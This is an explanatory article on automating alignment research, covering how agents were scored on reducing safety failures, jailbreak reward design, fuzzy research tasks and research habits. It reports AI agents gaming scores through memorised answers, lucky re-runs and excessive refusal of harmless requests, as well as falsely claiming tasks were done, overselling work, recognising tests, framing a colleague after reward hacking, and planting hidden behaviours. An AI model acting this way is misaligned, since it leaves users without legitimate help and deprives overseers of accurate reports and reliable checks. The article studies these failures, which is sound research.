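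Chen and colleagues started 30 new searches from the human ideas, and these searches did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that repeated feedback mattered more than the starting idea. Finding out whether the agents are better researchers or just had more attempts would require a contest in which people also see their scores.

### Ten failures at once

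Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran searches that scored ten safety dimensions together. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both larger open models. Each agent had eight GPUs, so each search had about 16,000 GPU-hours available. Petri scored each submitted model based on 548 conversations.

An ordinary geometric mean was too strict for ten dimensions, because the untrained models were already close to safe on most of them and had little room to improve. The researchers instead used

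score = (m / 10) · (geometric mean over the m dimensions that improved)

Under this formula, a small improvement on one dimension can lower the score. Suppose a method closes half the gap on nine dimensions. If the tenth doesn't improve, the score is 0.9 · 0.5 = 45%. If the method closes 1% of the gap on the tenth, that dimension enters the geometric mean and the score falls to 34%. The method has to close about 17% of that gap to get back to 45%. The agents don't seem to have exploited this, since nine of the ten best accepted submissions for GLM-4-32B improved every dimension. But an agent trained on this score could learn to leave its hardest problem untouched.

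The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B. Because a model can look safe in an audit without being safe, the researchers also rejected models that produced gibberish, which a judge would rate as harmless, and models that had become better at recognizing a test.

They also tried the method on a much stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. After more than 50 attempts, the best model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples.

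Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the agent worked on ten failures, while production training has to cover many more kinds of behaviour. The agent also chose its data by the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The experiment does show that a slightly weaker model can make large, measurable improvements to a stronger one when the failures are already known.

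### Reduced attack success as a reward

For jailbreaks and prompt injections, the usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. A designer can reward an agent for lowering it. The reward is the closed fraction, (a_0 − a_1) / a_0, where a_0 is the rate before training and a_1 is the rate afterwards. A fall from 60% to 15% gives a reward of 0.75.

The attack success rate depends on the attacker's strength and number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts at the same harmful request has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The same defence could therefore have an attack success rate of 5% or 64%, depending on whether the evaluator counts attempts or requests.

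Many benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. Chen and colleagues' jailbreak suite combined three kinds of attack: a string of characters added to the request, a role-playing persona, and a rewording of the request. An agent needs a broader defence to stop all three than to stop one. But a real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it, and published defences that stopped known attacks have failed against attackers who did this.

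The easiest way to stop attacks is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In the jailbreak runs on a single benchmark, Chen and colleagues limited how many harmless requests a model could refuse. On HarmBench, methods that broke the limit closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that respected it. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Without the limit, the methods that broke it would have led the leaderboard. The most extreme of these left a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

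The same thing happened in the joint search on GLM-4-32B. The top submission scored 48.0 out of 100, but the best one that passed every check scored only 21.6. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections.

A pass-or-fail limit still leaves some room for this trick. The evaluator rejected a model only if it was confident that refusals had increased, so the search could push refusals up to the edge of what the evaluator could detect. Both winning models from the joint searches had slightly worse refusal ratings than the untrained models and only just passed. A designer could instead multiply the two goals together, so that every lost harmless answer costs something:

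| Model (invented figures) | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered | 1 − attack success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Careful defence | 20% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

The harmless requests in the test have to resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise a model could learn to refuse every question about chemicals, including how to store bleach safely, and lose no points because the harmless requests were all about recipes and arithmetic.

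The reward also needs fresh attackers. Petri's auditor invents a new disguise for each harmful request, which is better than a fixed list, but an attacker that spent days studying one defence would be a harder test. A designer could reward a second agent for breaking the first agent's defences, and score each defence by its worst result:

reward = 1 − max(a_1, …, a_k)

where a_1 to a_k are the success rates of k different attackers. With rates of 5%, 10% and 70%, the average is a comfortable 28%, but anyone who uses the third attack will usually succeed.

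If the attackers improve during training, scores from different weeks are not comparable. A defence may get stronger while its measured attack success rate rises. The evaluator would have to rerun the old defences against the new attackers to check for progress, which adds to the cost of every reward.

### What made these problems scorable

In both experiments, people did much of the difficult work before the agents started. They defined each failure, built or chose the tests, and found settings in which an experiment took between 30 minutes and two hours. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, and then picked the model with the most room to improve. These choices make progress easier to measure, but also easier to achieve than on a typical model.

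*Alignment is not solved*, an essay on the state of the field, lists weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems they can't fully check) and unsupervised elicitation (getting a model to use what it knows without labels) as areas where PGR can measure progress. But PGR requires true labels, which researchers have in experiments because the "strong" model is still weak enough for people to check. They wouldn't have true labels for a system beyond human judgement, so they would have to trust a method because it had worked on easier problems.

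*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the wider project on similar grounds. It argues that even agents that aren't trying to deceive are likely to produce convincing alignment research with undetected errors, and that inferring real alignment from results on proxies is itself hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is safer because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog edition of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner go further and call the benchmark "objective". The single-benchmark results count against that word because, although each score was definite, it often showed only how a fix did on one test and not whether it had corrected the failure.

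The evidence would also be stronger if it came from more than one organization. Both experiments came from the same Anthropic programme, and in August Claude models proposed the methods, checked them for cheating and audited the results. A model may overlook the same problems as the related model whose work it checks. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, so an outside group could rerun the searches with a different auditor and with attackers that the agents' methods have not been tested against.

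## Alignment research that has no outcome to score

The Anthropic agents could search for ways to reduce deception because people had already chosen the tests that would measure success. Choosing tests and interpreting their results are also alignment research, and no program can yet check whether a researcher has done them well.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described tasks as lying on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a paper implies.

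Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise one at a glance, so a developer can train a model on their answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute worry about a narrower class, *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible aether.

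Adding reviewers corrects random errors but not systematic ones. If nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time, independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. If a common misconception makes each of them right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 10% of the time, and adding reviewers lowers that further. An agent trained on their verdicts would learn the misconception.

### Where the boundary falls

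The work of writing a probe can mostly be scored automatically, because a program can measure how well the probe classifies labelled examples it hasn't seen. But if all the examples of lying come from conversations in which researchers told the model to lie, a probe could score 99% by detecting the instruction rather than the lying. A program can test for this too, but only after someone has thought of the problem.

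Designing an evaluation is a fuzzier task. A program can check that the scores are repeatable and that a model trained to misbehave does worse than an ordinary one. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. The program would probably not check for this mistake. A person would be unlikely to make it and so might not look for it.

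A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a flaw, like the models with hidden behaviours in AuditBench. Researchers who have a natural failure to compare it with can judge the resemblance by checking whether the same detector works on both. If nobody has yet confirmed the failure in an ordinary model, they can only argue about how it would probably look.

Choosing a research direction is the fuzziest of these tasks. The results may take years, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have produced.

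### How sound studies could add up to a wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make their successors safe. In each generation, agents and people study the next model and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the model isn't *scheming* (that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess the next one.

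The argument assumes that the agents aren't sabotaging the research. It also doesn't cover the case where nobody finds a way to make the next model safe, because the developer would at least know that. The remaining danger is that an assessment looks convincing but is wrong.

A developer can't put a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer who wants an AI that makes money could reward it for the value of a pretend portfolio, then a real one, then a whole company. Each measure is more direct and riskier than the last, but the developer can usually survive a failure and learn from it. It may also be hard to judge whether a capabilities idea is good, but a good one eventually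 raises a benchmark score. A direct test of a superintelligent model's alignment, however, could end in catastrophe.

Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, model organisms and probes. Someone then has to judge how well each result predicts the model's behavior in deployment, and that judgment is fuzzy and hard to supervise.

Somebody also has to combine the results, whose errors are likely to be correlated. Agents may share weights and training data, reviewers may share biases, and studies may share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading. The overall assessment can be far too confident even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

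Later experiments showed physicists that they were wrong about the aether. Alignment researchers can't count on finding their mistakes in time, because an error may become apparent only after the developer has deployed the model.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Eight obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, so the subtle share rises from 20% to 69%. Any review has this effect, but training on reviewers' approval also rewards an agent for errors they miss. Agents may also produce more work than people can read carefully, and eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

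Bowkis and colleagues show how the plan could fail without sabotage, but they report no experiments of their own and give no probability of such a failure. Their historical cases establish that experts can share a mistake for decades, but not how often alignment researchers do.

### What correlation does to three tests

Suppose three tests each miss 10% of flawed models. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same model

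0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.1%

of the time. If they always miss the same models, the figure is 10%.

A small shared weakness is enough to lose most of the benefit. Suppose 2% of flawed models can recognise a test and pass all three for that reason. To keep each test's miss rate at 10%, each must miss 8.2% of the other flawed models. If those misses are independent, the share of flawed models that pass everything is

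0.02 + 0.98 · 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

which is about 20 times the figure for independent tests. The last column below assumes that 20% of models are flawed before testing and that sound models always pass.

| Relation between the tests | Flawed models that pass all three | Chance that a model that passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Shared weakness in 2% of cases | 2.05% | 0.5% |
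| Always miss the same models | 10% | 2.4% |

If the tests share a weakness, adding seven more of the same kind would lower the 2.05% only to 2.00%. Instead adding one test that also misses 10% of flawed models, but doesn't depend on whether a model recognises tests, would lower it to about 0.2%.

The weakness is hard to find in the data. AuditBench has 56 deliberately flawed models. With that many, two of these tests would both miss about 1.5 models on average, compared with 0.6 if the tests were independent. Deliberately flawed models may also be unable to recognise a test, which would make the tests look independent. Comparing tests in pairs isn't enough either. If every model that gets past two of three tests also gets past the third, the tests can be independent in every pair and still all miss 1% of flawed models, ten times the share expected if all three were independent.

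A cautious assessor could assume the worst case, in which 10% of flawed models pass all three tests. The share can't be higher, no matter how the tests are related. But on that assumption, adding more tests with the same miss rate would not lower the estimate, and the developer needs an assessment that is accurate and shows low risk.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using *Bayesian belief networks*, which safety engineers use to map which pieces of evidence depend on which others. Building one still requires knowing the dependencies, and these can change from one model to the next. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. An assessor could instead have an agent pick a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

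### The case for treating alignment as normal science

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In *number-go-up research*, a metric shows whether the work succeeded. In *normal science*, researchers run experiments, interpret them and test the predictions that follow. In *conceptual research*, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it. This category includes philosophy, futurism, and some threat models and safety strategies. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because it made testable predictions.

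Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a weak one of judging conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as the top human experts mainly takes more empirical work of the kind people already do. These AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research.

Those experiments could improve two ways of evaluating work, which are checking the work itself and examining how it was produced. For example, a reader can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking the physics or by looking into who wrote the book and how. Similarly, if people can't check an agent's conceptual argument, they might rely on evidence about the agent, such as how it behaves on work they can check and what interpretability tools reveal. Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help,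 because companies that want to automate biology or capabilities research face many of the same evaluation problems.

His case is weakest for the overall assessment of risk. He accepts that combining diverse evidence into an accurate estimate is partly conceptual, and that methods for checking philosophical arguments are hard to test without known right answers. Good behaviour on checkable work is also evidence of good behaviour on other work only if it generalises, which is uncertain.

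Even normal science depends on noticing when an experiment doesn't measure what everyone thinks it does. A reviewer can often confirm such a mistake once an agent points it out, but has much less to check when the agent reports that a study has none. A reward for confirmed objections would therefore not measure how many important ones the agent had missed.

A modest version of Carlsmith's case still holds despite these objections. The agents need only match top human researchers, and in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects that people can read and understand work at that level because it is in their own field. But Carlsmith points out that people who review a colleague's work often have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may not have that assurance about an agent.

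### Learning from flawed human ratings

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its April experiment partly because a solution might extend to work that is harder to score. For example, with a good enough method, a stronger model could learn from people's often mistaken ratings of research plans to judge plans better than those people did. Developers could then use its judgements to train other agents. Wen and colleagues likewise expect a general solution to make progress possible on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade.

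The difficulty is choosing the method, because nobody could calculate the PGR without true labels for project plans. The developer would therefore have to trust a method that had worked on easier tasks.

Human errors may also differ from those of a small language model. The agents' label-correcting method works when the strong model's answers are right where its teacher's labels are wrong. On a fuzzy question, the strong model may have learned the raters' misconception from human writing, and its agreement with them would look like evidence that their labels are correct.

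A more realistic experiment could use tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for testing oversight methods. Non-experts would supply the ratings, and experts would supply the answers. Success would show that a method can overcome the raters' ignorance, but not that it can overcome mistakes that experts also make.

Leike reports that Anthropic's researchers focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress. Their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks they have labels for, so their techniques had little to improve. If so, the techniques might still work on tasks where reasoning helps, but the researchers would need better tasks to find out.

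### People as designers of metrics

People may not need to train agents on fuzzy tasks if they can keep turning fuzzy problems into ones that can be scored. Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Where no metric exists, Leike suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and refining it until it is hard to hack. Anthropic adds that running many cheap experiments might make up for agents' poor sense of which ideas are promising.

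The 2026 experiments did work this way, but designing the metric still takes fuzzy judgement. A designer can fix only the hacks that someone notices. A flaw in a metric can also cause correlated errors, because every method that agents tune to that metric can inherit it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow when agents start writing the metrics themselves. Similarly, running many experiments makes up for poor judgement only if a reliable test can pick out the good results.

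Leike says that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. Automating the rest of the work would therefore probably save a lot of time, but a decision can be important even if it is made quickly. A team that takes an afternoon to choose a measure of deception can waste thousands of GPU-hours if it chooses the wrong one.

### What can be scored today

The table sorts alignment work by the best score now available for it. A task is scorable by proxy if a program or model can score something related to the goal, but somebody must judge how closely the two are related.

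| Work | Scorable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running experiment code | Now | Tests can check most of the result |
| Training a strong model on weak labels | Now | Experimenters have the true labels |
| Reducing a named failure on chosen benchmarks | Now | The claim covers only those benchmarks |
| Finding a planted behaviour | Now | The builders know the answer |
| Making a released model safer in general | By proxy | Automated audits cover only some situations and rely on a model's verdict |
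| Containing a model that may be scheming | By proxy | The score depends on how good the simulated attackers are |
| Explaining how a network works | By proxy | An explanation can predict activity without being right |
| Designing an evaluation | By proxy | It can be tried on planted flaws, which may differ from natural ones |
| Judging whether a model organism is realistic | No | There may be no natural case to compare it with |
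| Choosing a research direction | No | Results come late, and nobody sees the alternatives |
| Developing a threat model that nobody can yet test | No | People can only argue about it |
| Making an overall safety assessment | No | Nobody can safely observe the outcome |

Where a task belongs in the table depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Anthropic's August study scored reductions in deception and sycophancy on benchmarks. Those reductions are only a proxy if the researcher wants to claim that the model has become trustworthy.

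Tasks can also become easier to check. Carlsmith notes that researchers once had only theoretical arguments about deceptive AI and can now test some of them because models have become more capable. Safety assessments are harder to make checkable, because even after a better experiment on today's model, researchers still have to use their judgement about the next one.

Tasks that look easy to score can also require judgment. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to build and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. The count of failures is exact, but it depends on these decisions.

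### Does skill on scored tasks carry over?

If developers can't reward good judgement directly, they may hope it develops through training on tasks they can score. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the scored task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. To predict them well, an agent might have to learn what makes models lie, which would help it design new experiments. But it might instead learn the quirks of the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, it could predict their results perfectly while knowing little about honesty.

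For the skill to carry over, doing better on the scored task must go with doing better on the true one. This relationship must still hold when the agent moves from training to real research, and so must the agent's performance. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to real research, partly because developers can keep training on data from deployment. The relationship between the two tasks is harder to check because that requires a way to grade the true task.

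They suggest grading agents on completed research too recent to be in their training data. An agent could receive a project's early notes and code and continue the work, and graders could compare its decisions with what the researchers later learned. To test whether skill gained from scored tasks carries over to this work, a developer would compare two copies of a model, one with extra training on scored tasks. If the trained copy wrote better code but didn't choose better experiments, the skill would not have carried over. Even a positive result would cover only questions that people had already answered.

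The existing evidence is indirect. Models write well and, in Carlsmith's view, are already decent at philosophy. Leike reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed his team's interview on research brainstorming. But these models also learned from human writing and human feedback, so we can't tell from their abilities what training on checkable rewards contributed. Bowkis and colleagues attribute good writing mainly to feedback from people or models, which works because people can recognise good writing.

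Other evidence suggests that agents behave worse on harder work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems often oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These tests are better evidence about honesty than about research judgement, but an agent that hides problems makes fuzzy work harder to supervise.

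Scores on long tasks may not reveal the gap. *benchmarking real work* argues that existing benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks and so might overestimate how well agents do long projects. It proposes saving a software project's code and rough plan before an engineer starts work, then giving the same job to an agent. Because the engineer has just done the work, they could grade the agent's version with much less effort than an outsider could. Alignment researchers could collect tasks in the same way, but any mistake in their own work would still affect the grades they gave.

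## Research habits that outcome rewards teach and neglect

Careful researchers remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, write down what failed, and ask whether a test measures the right thing. An outcome reward can teach these habits only if they raise the score.

### Who benefits from a habit, and when

Suppose a model uses some habit with probability p. If the habit leads to an average reward of R₁, and working without it leads to R₀, the expected reward is

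E[r] = p · R₁ + (1 − p) · R₀

A policy gradient strengthens the habit if R₁ is greater than R₀, because using the habit more often then raises the expected reward. It weakens the habit if R₁ is smaller, and on average leaves it unchanged if the two are equal.

Most research habits use resources that could otherwise raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent has 20 training runs, and each run it uses on new ideas adds 0.5 points to its final score on average. An *ablation*, which removes one part of a method to see what that part contributed, takes one run and so forgoes 0.5 points. If the result saves the agent from two useless runs, it can use those runs on new ideas, for a net gain of 0.5 points. Training discourages an ablation that only helps a reader understand the finished method, because it lowers the score by 0.5 points.

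Timing also matters, because the reward includes only benefits that arrive before the rollout ends. In the August study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues had each agent start every attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it had already tried. If a developer trained an agent this way and counted the whole 48-hour run as one rollout, keeping a good memory file would increase the reward. If each attempt were its own rollout, keeping the file would not increase that attempt's reward, because the file would only help later attempts.

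Sharing results has the same problem. The five agents in each team posted their findings to a forum, and when Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy search, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from one run, so the effect is uncertain. But suppose five agents in one GRPO group would each score 20, and one of them shares a finding that lifts the other four to 25. The group's mean rises to 24, and the agent that helped is now 4 points below it. Rewarding the team's best score would remove this penalty but make it harder to tell which agent deserved credit.

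These arguments give a prediction for each habit:

| Habit | Possible benefit to the score | Prediction under an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Shows where to spend the next run | Survives during the search, but not for the final write-up |
| Recording failures | Stops the agent repeating them | Private notes survive, reports for others don't |
| Explanation | None, unless the evaluator requires it | Shrinks to the required minimum |
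| Replication | Prevents the agent building on a lucky result | Survives if the evaluator averages results, but becomes luck-seeking if the best one counts |
| Simplicity | Fewer bugs and shorter runs | Survives only where complexity is costly |
| Questioning the metric | None, unless the agent exploits the flaw | Disappears, or turns into reward hacking |

Most of the available evidence comes from agents with fixed weights, whose habits came from earlier training and from their instructions.

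### Ablations, failures and explanations

In the April weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues gave their agents no prescribed workflow, but the agents still usually ran extensive ablations and removed most of the parts that didn't help. In development runs, agents without a workflow also tested doubtful assumptions with quick experiments that used little compute before starting full training, whereas agents given a fixed sequence of steps had rushed into it. Both habits save experiments, so they fit the prediction.

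Wen and colleagues also point out that automated research records every failed attempt by default, while human researchers usually publish only what worked. This is an advantage, and the logs could help train later agents. But the software keeps the logs, so they aren't evidence that an agent would choose to report its failures. Someone also has to find the useful failures among hundreds of hours of work.

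An agent may not use a record even when it is clear. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. One system's instructions stated that training for 100 passes over the data caused overfitting and that the agent should not test it again. Agents still tried it at least six times across several runs, reasoning that circumstances had changed. An outcome reward might discourage this within a single run, where the wasted experiment can reduce the agent's own reward.

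Agents in the August study kept explaining their methods because the software required it. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper with its motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the run. The evaluator did not score unapproved methods, so an agent could not earn any reward without writing the paper.

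Without such a requirement, agents' descriptions can become hard to follow. In one set of automated alignment runs, teams of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for up to about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions per run. The agents described their work in increasingly private shorthand, and the researchers struggled to tell what they were doing. The researchers found it useful to copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it was trying to achieve, though the copy could lie.

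### More parts, and fewer kinds of method

Wen and colleagues measured complexity by code length, the length of a simplified description of the code, and a rating by Claude. Complexity rose early in the search, then levelled off while scores kept improving. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each paper's method from 1 to 100, and the ratings rose over time for all ten failures. More complex methods had higher scores overall, but largely because later methods were both more complex and better. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the relationship was weaker or reversed.

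Noise alone can make methods more complicated. Suppose an agent tries 150 versions of a method, each with one more useless part than the best so far, and keeps a part whenever the score sets a new record. If all versions are equally good and their noise is independent, version i has a 1/i chance of setting a record. The expected number of useless parts it keeps is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150 ≈ 4.6

An ablation with several seeds would expose most of these parts, but removing them wouldn't raise the true score. Ablations may be one reason complexity levelled off in the April experiment, where agents ran many of them, but neither study tested this.

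Agents also tended to settle on the same approach. Wen and colleagues sorted ideas into eleven families and measured their diversity with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is 3.2 bits. If seven work on one family and the other two on one each, it is 1.0. Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. A second team, whose nine agents each started from a different direction, stayed more diverse, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

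The August study found even stronger convergence. On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some responses over others. Chen and colleagues trace this to the dominant literature on each problem. The agents could change approach, and did so on two other failures when another approach worked better. Diversity didn't predict a better score, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help. Convergence therefore seems to hurt the score in some searches but not in others. Even when it doesn't, it leaves readers with little evidence about untried approaches. Training on the score could narrow the range further, as it did in Si and colleagues' experiment, where two stock ideas took over.

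### Same instructions, different habits

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, the same problem from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The app has to work out from an error-filled speech transcript which verses a person recited and where each one begins. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour, and could edit only its own solution. The score added three kinds of error, so lower was better, and a blank program scored 2.0.

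Both agents invented much the same algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078, while Codex continued and reached 0.007. Much of Codex's extra improvement came from memorising answers. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 specific verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program matched a single garbled transcript directly to the right verse. Memorising was easy because the agents worked on the same 258 recordings that determined their score, and the error report printed the correct verse numbers.

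In a second experiment, the researchers held back 107 recordings, removed the answers from the error report, told both agents about the hidden test, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped memorising. On the hidden recordings, its errors in finding and separating verses averaged 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude. Codex lost the overall comparison only because one of its programs misclassified a recording that wasn't a recitation as one, which added 0.5 to that run's score. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show which one stopped the memorising.

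Three runs of each agent on one task are too few to establish a fixed trait of either company's models, and Claude agents in the Anthropic experiments re-ran unchanged models in the hope of a lucky score. The comparison does show that agents scored the same way can have different habits. Claude gave up points by refusing to write special cases, and an outcome reward on those visible recordings would have trained it to stop refusing.

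Both agents also independently flagged the supplied answer for the same recording as probably wrong and declined to fit it. A person later confirmed the error. Claude saved notes for "future runs", although they could not have raised its score in the current run. The researchers had to treat the notes as a risk to the experiment, because a later run could have read them and gained an unfair advantage.

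### When the metric is wrong

Reporting one bad label is easier than questioning the whole score. One of the Amazon systems sorted books into a hierarchy of groups, and Chandran and colleagues scored it by how similar the books in each group were:

coherence = 0.5 · L1 + 0.3 · L2 + 0.2 · L3

Here L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities at the three levels, from broad to narrow. The agent found it could raise coherence by creating many more groups. The deepest groups then often contained a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing.

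The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all at once the targets for coherence, genre purity and group size. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflicted and that more tuning would not have helped. The score did not reward checking whether the targets were feasible, and the agent kept optimising without doing so, a failure the researchers call *metric fixation*.

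One team of agents in the leaderboard runs was an exception. Its task was to install a hidden behaviour in a model so that the behaviour would survive further training, and the first methods already scored close to the maximum. The agents then designed harder tests of their own and used them to find better methods. A second run did much the same. The researchers considered this their most successful task, and suggest that the agents could pursue the task's purpose because they could no longer raise the score.

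On a different task, where a language model gave noisy scores to essays, the agents repeatedly submitted nearly identical essays to get a lucky score. The researchers asked them to do better research, but the agents mostly stuck to the original instruction to maximise the score. One agent began collecting new data after it was restarted with an empty context, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place.

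### Research without a score to climb

If pursuing a score suppresses good habits, removing the score might bring them back. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished conference papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing time to write a paper on each question. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

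The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. They also reported negative results honestly, dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted, and supplied code to reproduce their findings. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking.

The weaknesses were in judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called a "huge leap". AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and identified many of the problems human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain why they didn't do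 this work. The writing was also so dense that the researchers asked for a clearer version.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent found more realistic data. The evidence is limited to two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent could not simply report that it had failed to answer the question. The study doesn't show what caused the poor judgement, because it didn't compare models with different amounts of training on outcome rewards. But it does suggest that removing the score is not enough to produce good research.

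### What training on hackable rewards instils

To find out what a reward teaches, researchers have to train a model with it and compare the model's behavior before and after. The clearest of these experiments study reward hacking. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this result with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute.

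In one experiment, four models were trained on programming problems with three known ways to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had first learned about the cheats from about 70,000 artificial documents. All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most training settings, and the two Olmo models did so in the second.

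Other misconduct was less consistent. The table shows the second version, with two runs of each Olmo model. The average covers six tests of misbehaviour, including whether a model will frame a colleague.

| Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

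In the worst run, the framing test alone contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points, so the average is misleading about how widely the misconduct spread. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same problems with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after learning to cheat than after this ordinary training. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because ordinary training also somewhat increased its misconduct. The documents had already increased misconduct in Olmo 32B before any reinforcement learning.

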